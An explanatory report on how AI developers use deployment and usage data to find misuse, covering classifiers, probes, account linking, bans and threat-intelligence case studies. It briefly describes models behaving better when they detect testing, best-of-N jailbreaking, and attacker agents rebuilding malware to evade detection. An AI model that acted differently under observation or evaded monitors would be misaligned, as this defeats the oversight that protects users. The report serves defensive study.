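# AI safety work that depends on developers' deployment and usage data

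## What do AI developers see that outsiders do not?

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Much of the work happens before release, when researchers write difficult prompts, give them to a model and grade the replies. Other work can start only after the public has the model, because it depends on records of what people ask, what the model answers and what it does on their behalf. The companies that run the models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), hold most of these records.

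AI developers hold usage data because people use their products through servers the developers control. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it goes to servers under OpenAI's control, which send back the model's reply. The same servers handle tool calls, which are requests the model makes to other software, for example to search the web or run code. The prompts, responses and tool calls from real use are called production traffic. Usage data consists of production traffic and the account details, feedback and safety flags attached to it.

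Chatbot conversations are private and one-to-one, so outsiders have very little to observe, whereas researchers who study social media can at least read public posts. Nicholas (2024) called this problem the "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy* and wrote that AI companies at the time gave outsiders no information about how people ended up using their products. The gap has narrowed a little since, but in 2026 Anthropic still described data on real-world use as "concentrated in a handful of labs". Outsiders can read the analyses that companies publish, which often answer the companies' questions rather than the outsiders', or work with public datasets, which lean towards casual use.

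### What a company can record

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the data Google collects through Gemini, including prompts, files, photos, shared screens, everything Gemini generates, users' feedback, device identifiers, crash logs, general location and subscription details. It also lists data from connected apps and, on phones, call and message logs and contacts. When Gemini operates a remote browser for someone, Google may collect screen captures and login cookies from that browser.

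Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside evaluators generally cannot get the raw version. This access matters for judging whether a model misled someone knowingly or just made a mistake.

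Developers also have information about who their users are. According to the May 2026 version of its *US privacy policy*, OpenAI collects a ChatGPT user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, transaction history, IP address and device identifiers. It also receives information from outside security partners. Anthropic may ask users to confirm their age or identity, according to the July 2026 entry in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

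Companies produce some usage data themselves. They use automated systems called misuse classifiers to score conversations or accounts for likely breaches of the usage policy, and they record the scores. They also record refusals, errors, the model version that answered, and when users regenerated or rated a reply.

Links between sessions may be more informative than any single item of data. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email chasing an unpaid bill. The user might be running a phishing scam or might be dreading an awkward talk with an associate about money, and the conversation alone does not show which. A scam would seem more likely if the same account had requested four hundred such emails, each to a different stranger. Even then, the developer usually does not learn what happened after the user copied the text.

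An outsider with an ordinary subscription to a model sees their own prompts, the final replies and whatever tool activity the product displays. They can try to provoke bad behaviour, and many companies invite researchers to do so. They cannot see other people's conversations, find out whether a classifier flagged a message, or tell whether two suspicious accounts share a payment card.

### What usage data adds to laboratory tests

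Prevalence is the share of conversations in which a given behaviour occurs. A laboratory test can show that a model will do something under certain prompts, but not how often users send those prompts. Nicholas gives an example from 2024, when researchers at the AI Democracy Project found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, including incorrect polling places. Google soon stopped Gemini from answering election questions. This might have spared many voters a wrong answer, or it might have kept even more from getting a right one. The effect depends on how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they had been asking, which nobody outside Google could check.

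Usage data can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan and Carroll describe one they named "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to call its web search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. This is simple to test for once somebody has noticed it, but few people would have listed it as a danger in advance. Someone has to search the data without a fixed list of problems to find such failures, because a classifier built to find ten known problems will miss an eleventh in real conversations, just as a fixed test would.

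The remaining advantage is that data from real use is less affected by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will get a better score than it deserves. Laboratory prompts are often easy to recognise because they are tidy, extreme or oddly convenient, unlike most prompts from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in past real conversations. Their estimates of evaluation awareness under this method were much closer to those for production traffic than estimates from traditional tests were. A model can also mistake a real user for a tester, and Sheahan and Carroll claim only that evidence from real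 use is "less vulnerable" to the problem.

All of this takes volume, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations and a researcher draws *n* of them at random. Each one is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one case is whatever is left over. For a true rate of 0.003%, or three in 100,000, and a sample of 100,000 conversations, the figures that Sheahan and Carroll use, that gives:

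1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95

A behaviour that occurs in three of every 100,000 conversations would have about a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, even if the prompts were a perfect sample of real use. But a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce 3,000 cases daily.

Finding one case is also much easier than measuring the rate. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain three cases on average, but it could easily contain one or five by chance. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 cases, or about 3.3 million conversations. That is too many to read by hand, so another model has to grade them. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, a sample of 100,000 yields about 100 false alarms along with the three real cases.

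An outsider with a budget can buy 100,000 replies from a model, but will find it hard to get 100,000 prompts that resemble what people really send. One substitute for developers' usage data is WildChat, a public set of about one million ChatGPT conversations whose users consented to their release, though it dates from 2023 and 2024.

### Where developers cannot look

Developers cannot see some usage data either, because of users' choices or contracts, and how much a company can see depends heavily on which product a person uses. The table gives the main published terms as they stood between March and November 2026. The terms for personal accounts come from OpenAI's privacy policy and its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice. The terms for the API, the interface through which other companies' software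 sends requests to a model, come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Product | Training on conversations | Ordinary retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; Temporary Chats up to 30 days | Content or accounts banned for policy violations; legal duties |
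| Claude, personal plans (Anthropic) | If the user's setting allows it | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training pipelines if the user allows training | Flagged chats 2 years, their safety scores 7 years; feedback 5 years |
| Gemini Apps (Google) | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
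| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, for most functions | Legal duties; preventing harm |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | No, without express permission | None by default; 30 days for the most capable models | Flagged sessions, up to 2 years |

Consent for personal accounts is weaker than the table may suggest. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the law professor Théodore Christakis compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and finds that all five companies train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic presents its setting as a choice, but it told existing users that after 8 October 2025 they would have to make that choice to keep using Claude. Christakis also reports that at two or more of the five companies, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's opt-out for the whole conversation.

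Developers still monitor chats for safety when users opt out of training. Google, for example, uses these chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. But it has less time to examine them. If it keeps a chat for only 72 hours, it will struggle to reconstruct a scheme that unfolded over a month. Opt-outs can also bias research. If a company studies only conversations from people who permit reuse, the conversations it misses may well be more sensitive.

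Developers see less of how people use their models through business customers' products. If a firm builds a tutoring app on the API, its thousands of users may all reach the developer under one account. Eligible OpenAI customers can also keep their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but OpenAI then makes them responsible for policing their own users. Under the strictest arrangement, zero data retention, the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request.

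Automated checks still run on each request under zero data retention. But OpenAI concedes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks judge each interaction separately, and its staff cannot go back and read the content afterwards. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires companies to report them. Some attacks cannot be detected from a single interaction. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, each of which may look like noise, in the hope that one gets through.

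Anthropic and OpenAI first responded to this problem in opposite ways. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts, and explained why in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering zero retention and add a system called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

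Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved closer together. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. But Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for a limited time, while it introduces a scheme that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models. An alert without the text behind it may be enough to suspend an account, but it is a poor basis for working out what a new kind of attack looks like.

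When a cloud company resells a model, the usage records go to that company instead of the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude and OpenAI's models through its Bedrock service. When Claude Fable 5 came out, InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) that Bedrock customers had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, which no earlier model on the service had required. As of November 2026, under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock no longer shares any customer content with model providers. AWS keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and does any human review itself, but it keeps nothing from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic its classifiers flag and does not pass it on, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

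Anthropic handles the data itself when customers reach Claude through Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Amazon Bedrock. On Bedrock, Amazon holds the data, so an attacker who split one operation between a Claude subscription and a Bedrock account would leave some of the evidence with Anthropic and the rest with Amazon.

A developer may have no records of how its open-weight models are used. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run it on their own machines without sending requests to the company. Nicholas noted that such models may have no central body able to monitor their use. OpenAI has released some open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models but exempts these.

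Four kinds of safety work depend on the records that companies hold. Safety teams search traffic for misuse. Investigators publish threat-intelligence reports on malicious operations that a company found and cut off. Researchers study use in aggregate, with tools such as Anthropic Insights that summarise conversations without showing them to the researcher. Developers look for their own models' failures in past and simulated conversations.

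## How do developers find misuse in their traffic?

Developers first use software to look for misuse, because a large AI product has too much traffic for people to read it all. People then review what the software flags. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes six steps: the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, strengthens its safeguards and shares what it learned. A case can also end at the first step, when a classifier blocks a reply and no person reviews it.

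### Scoring conversations

A misuse classifier takes the text of a conversation and outputs a score or a category. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to recognise particular kinds of violation, and several can run at once. If a score is high, the system can block the reply, add instructions that steer Claude away from a harmful answer, or flag the account for review.

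Checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being checked could double the cost of running the service. Developers therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and a better one examines only what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage could be set to flag exchanges too readily because it only escalated them and did not refuse them.

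The first stage that needs the least computation is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states as it processes a prompt. The model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade in which the probe's score settled a case if it was very high or very low, and a language model classified the rest. With about 8% of cases sent to the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margin of error was wide.

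OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of checks on the model the company released in September. The first tier checks only whether a conversation has relevant biology, chemistry or cybersecurity content. The second tier, a model trained to reason about safety policy, classifies the reply using a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

Cybersecurity is especially hard to screen because someone who asks for help finding a flaw in a program may want to fix it or use it to break in, and the two requests can look almost the same. Kramár's team set their thresholds by weighing different kinds of error, giving the most weight to false alarms on innocent traffic.

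### Why most alarms can be false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
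|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,940 | 9,899,060 | 10,000,000 |

About 0.94% of alarms are real (950 ÷ 100,940). Improving the catch rate would hardly change this, since even a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful conversations would be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% instead would leave about 5,000 false alarms and make about 16% of all alarms real.

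Staffing is the most obvious problem. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm (another invented figure), checking every alarm takes about 8,400 hours, or nearly nine hours for each real case. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need more than a thousand reviewers working eight-hour days.

Those reviewers would also read almost 100,000 private conversations in which nobody had done anything wrong. Some would be especially sensitive, since a frightened person asking about poisons may set off the same alarm as a poisoner. If the company automatically banned users after one alarm, it could ban about 105 innocent users for every malicious one.

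A second classifier helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep about 900 of the real alarms and 1,000 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the mistakes overlap, because both classifiers can flag a security engineer's legitimate test as an attack.

Actual systems can flag much less traffic than the classifier in the example. In a trial that did not affect users, Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while the previous generation had refused 0.38%. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. But the rates include both correct and mistaken flags, and they cover only a narrow group of weapons. A company that also screens for fraud, hacking and harassment has to add the flags from those classifiers.

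The 50 missed conversations are harder to study than the false alarms because they are mixed in with almost 9.9 million others that nobody flagged. A reviewer picking conversations at random would have to read about 200,000 to find each one. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that every monitor tested caught harmful requests more often when the model refused them than when it answered them.

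### Linking conversations and accounts

Many requests look harmful only as part of a pattern. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier that scores each request separately cannot distinguish the two.

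Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization to find patterns of misuse after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. A model first summarizes a prompt and its reply, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user seemed to want and what happened in the real world as a result.

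Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, fit into one prompt. A model reads them together and writes a report on the different kinds of use and the harm they might cause. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a human reviewer sees the report, and cites the conversations that best support its conclusions. The reviewer reads the report first and, if the use looks like a violation, checks the cited conversations and a random sample of others.

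Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The account reports are harder to check because they contain more inference. However, they can cover harms missing from a fixed list of violations, because Anthropic told the model to flag anything plainly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. Excluding people Anthropic knew were testing its defences, the worst misuse the system found at the time was a small amount of advertising spam.

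One person can also spread a project over several accounts. OpenAI warns that someone can do harm by combining steps across sessions, accounts and products, even if it would allow each step on its own. Suppose thirty accounts each make an ordinary request for one short comment praising the same politician. If all thirty accounts opened in the same week and share a payment card, they are probably one operation. But the card number and opening dates don't appear in the conversations, so a system that reads only text will miss the connection, however accurate it is.

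This step uses scores, summaries and account details to identify a group of accounts that seem to belong together. Anthropic looks for sudden spikes in an account's activity and compares its records with outside reports on known attackers. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic has also found coordinated misuse by clustering conversations from many users.

Linking requests from the same user is harder when people reach a model through another company's app, since they may all share one account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets business customers choose whether to send an identifier for each of their users.

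Repeated alarms on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single alarm, for the same reason that a second classifier helps. If a classifier wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless conversations at random, the chance that it flags all of three given conversations from an innocent user is one in a million. But a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, might trigger it every day. Linking conversations by account therefore removes random false alarms much better than those caused by a user's job.

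### Review, attribution and bans

Human reviewers look at the flagged conversation, the messages around it and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether the conversation breaks the rules, needs a more detailed review or can be dismissed, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They work in secure systems that limit how much of a user's information they can see. Investigators take the more serious cases and work out what the person was doing and how.

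Attribution means working out who is behind the misuse. Investigators can compare technical traces from the accounts with records of earlier attacks. They may then report a name or a link to a known group, or conclude that the evidence is too weak to tell. A company can ban an account that broke its rules without knowing who runs it, but a good attribution helps it find the same actor's other accounts and warn possible victims.

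When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts, and it tries to detect any new ones they open. For biology and cybersecurity, its milder options include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, removing access to the most advanced capabilities, and inviting the user to apply to a programme for vetted professionals. OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for attack and defence, and accepts that its systems will flag some valuable defensive work. It also refers some threats of violence to the police.

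Business customers can lose access because of what their users do. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process for GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts the organisation off. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI's developer documentation describes narrower suspensions for customers that send an identifier for each user. If a tutoring company does this, OpenAI may suspend only the student concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole company may temporarily lose access.

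Appeals give some idea of how often companies ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans from 36,000 appeals, or about one in 24.

These figures do not give the rate of wrongful bans. The number of appeals in early 2026 was only about 3.5% of the number of bans. Some innocent people will have given up and opened an account elsewhere, while someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The number of bans is also a poor measure of misuse. It was about sixteen times the 690,000 that Anthropic had reported for the same six months of 2025, but Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for using Claude from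 countries where it is not offered.

### Using the findings to improve detection

Developers can use reviewed cases to test and improve their monitoring. Sumers and colleagues compared their system's account-level harm ratings with the reviewers' verdicts to measure how many of its alarms were right and how many real cases it caught. They rewrote the summariser's instructions to improve both. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on conversations from its investigators, borderline cases from production traffic, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet seen in real use.

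Developers can also use investigators' findings to update a classifier without adding users' conversations to its training data. Anthropic trains the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe on synthetic conversations, which a model generates from written rules about what to allow. When investigators find a new kind of misuse, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples.

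A classifier that learns mainly from misuse that has already been caught will improve mainly at catching similar misuse, so investigators need leads that do not come from the classifiers. Anthropic's team watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse that its detection systems may have missed.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's largest published analysis of this kind, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the threat intelligence team found the accounts. The study excludes other accounts banned for cyber misuse because they lacked enough detail about what the user had done.

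Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched the behaviour in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK divides attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For instance, staying hidden is a tactic, and disguising a malicious file is a technique for doing so. Every technique has a number, so investigators at different companies can tell whether they are describing the same behaviour.

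The 832 summaries yielded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer used Claude for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network they had already entered). An account can be counted in several rows of the table.

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
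| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They added together scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Multiplying these would have given a zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet. The total measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

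The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). One espionage operation received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because an AI agent carried out successive stages of the attack largely by itself, a behavior that ATT&CK has no entry for. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to detect the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing signals for this kind of autonomous operation.

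The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to about 56% in the second. The techniques also shifted towards work inside networks. Attempts to discover accounts on a target's system rose by 8.9%, while the development of attack capabilities fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

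Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share of caught attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the company catches 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, or 200 and 100 accounts, so 33% of those caught are higher-risk. It then improves its detection of serious attacks. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk group but now catches 25% of the higher-risk group, or 200 and 250 accounts. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

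Anthropic's result may still be real. The shift in what users asked for and the spread of tools that let models act by themselves both fit Anthropic's explanation. But the shift in techniques comes from the same caught accounts, so it cannot settle whether the result is real. Anthropic's safety classifiers also feed into the risk score, so a change in them could affect both which accounts enter the sample and how those accounts score.

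For the same reason, the study cannot show how common cyber misuse is. It includes only accounts that broke the rules, were caught and left a detailed record, and the chance of each probably varies with the kind of attacker. A careless beginner may be easier to catch than a professional, and someone who asks for help with twenty tasks leaves more to analyse than someone who asks for one. The 69% figure therefore applies to well-documented accounts that Anthropic caught, and could be too high or too low for attackers in general.

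The study also does not show how common misuse is, because it does not count the conversations that Anthropic screened or estimate how many harmful ones the screening missed. Estimating this would require applying the same checks to a large random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, with a grader accurate enough that its false alarms did not outnumber the real cases.

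## What do threat-intelligence reports show, and can they be checked?

Threat-intelligence reports give the public its most detailed view of misuse, because they describe what particular people asked a model to do and sometimes what those people did with the answers. Most of the evidence is in the companies' private records, so readers can check only the parts that also left evidence elsewhere.

### What a report contains

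OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides most of its cases into the actor, their behaviour, what the model produced and the impact. In one case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, used to run a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. A few of the scammers had given their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The group used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate messages and produce daily reports estimating how much money they could take from each victim.

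Reports are usually weakest on effects outside the platform. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. For influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1 (one community on one platform) to Category 6. The scale mainly measures how far content spreads, which is easier to observe than whether it persuaded anyone.

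A report may name the organisation behind the activity or only the country. OpenAI concluded that one group of users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy was probably in mainland China, because its members wrote prompts in the simplified characters used there and were mostly active during mainland office hours.

Some reports also list indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as a domain name or a file's digital fingerprint, that let others recognise the same attacker. They help others check a report because a company that finds one on its own network has evidence that did not come from the AI developer.

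### The reports so far

OpenAI began publishing these reports in early 2024. That May it described five influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year (OpenAI, 2024). In January 2025 Google found that attackers were using Gemini mostly for productivity gains. By November it had identified malware that called on a language model while running, though Google described the technique as "nascent".

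Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026, covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Microsoft also publishes relevant reports, but it often investigates from the victims' side because it protects their computers and email accounts.

At least two major reports have appeared since September 2026. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI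 Threat Tracker* (2026) described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish.

### GTG-20006 and the hotel networks

Anthropic gives each actor it tracks a number and the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says the group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

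The group used AI at every stage. Its agents registered domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. In the phishing campaigns, people intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to its own servers, which tried to infect their devices. Microsoft (2026) had described the same method on 31 July, under the name CaptiveCrunch, and the security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the activity eight days earlier. The table compares Anthropic's main claims with the outside evidence.

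| Anthropic's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| The group redirected hotel guests and sent them malware | Microsoft observed this on networks in several countries |
| It got in through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi | Microsoft had not established the route, but suspected shared services |
| It has links to the Russian state | Microsoft agrees; researchers differ on which agency |
| AI agents rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Microsoft saw rapid changes to the malware and signs of AI-written code |
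| It stole drone technology and identity records | Microsoft's report does not cover these thefts |

The two companies' accounts of how the attackers got in are consistent. Microsoft noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, which suggested that the attackers had reached something the venues shared. According to Anthropic, the group did this using stolen administrator credentials at the Wi-Fi companies. Some of the malware also seems to match, since Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc and Microsoft found one that disguised itself as a "Cloud Sync Service". However, Anthropic published second and refers to Microsoft's report, so it knew what Microsoft had found.

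Microsoft is only a partly independent check. It thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement that the attackers used AI in "a significant portion" of the operations may draw on the two companies' records. Microsoft's own published evidence of AI use is more limited. One program had such consistent code and thorough comments that Microsoft thought its author might have used AI to write it.

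The attackers' identity is less certain than the attack itself. Microsoft assesses that they belong to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. CPO Magazine reports that ReliaQuest had linked a similar hotel campaign to APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft acknowledges that the attack resembles an earlier APT28 operation but points to overlaps with Midnight Blizzard's tools, methods and choice of victims. Anthropic describes its own attribution as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, so it supports Microsoft's assessment less than an independent identification would.

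Outsiders can therefore be confident that the hotel attacks happened, but they depend on Anthropic's account of how AI agents and people divided the work, because the evidence is in the group's sessions with Claude. Anthropic also claims that attackers can now evade new detections faster than defenders deploy them, but qualifies this with "at least in theory".

### The Chinese influence operator

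In the GTG-20006 case, Anthropic saw much of the operation take place through Claude. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, OpenAI mostly saw documents about the operations. It banned a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had been using the account to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations".

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, fake complaints from foreign residents and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

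The status report mentioned an unusual hashtag, roughly "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators searched for and found in use on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October. Memes posted with it accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about tariffs, as the plan had proposed. Anyone could have seen these posts, but few people would have known to look for them or had reason to connect them to the Chinese police.

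OpenAI also found matches for several older claims. The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America had reported in October 2023 that such material was circulating in August of that year. The user also described creating fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents. OpenAI found five accounts impersonating one of them, Hui Bo, all created on the same day.

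These matches confirm that the campaigns existed, but they are weaker evidence of who ran them. An official writing for superiors could take credit for a rumour that somebody else started. OpenAI found some links between the campaigns. One X account that used the Takaichi hashtag had previously attacked two other targets the user described. The user also mentioned a website that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network, in 2024. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

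Other claims come only from the user, who said that 300 operators worked on influence operations in one province and that officers had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The user also said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and could say only that the posts it found did not appear to come from its own models.

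A status report is likely to make its author's unit look good, but one of these contained an unflattering figure. Fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's own search also suggested that the Takaichi campaign had reached few people. The most popular video on one YouTube channel had four views. However, platforms may have removed more successful posts before OpenAI looked, and harassment can hurt its target without reaching a wide audience.

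### How much does AI help attackers?

The companies have drawn quite different conclusions about how AI changes the way attackers work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI found attackers adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. A year later, it took much the same view of the Russian and Iranian operations, saying they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

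Anthropic, by contrast, says that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Google's assessment has moved in the same direction. According to ITPro, one attacker in Google's September report planned, built and ran a campaign to steal credentials in less than six hours.

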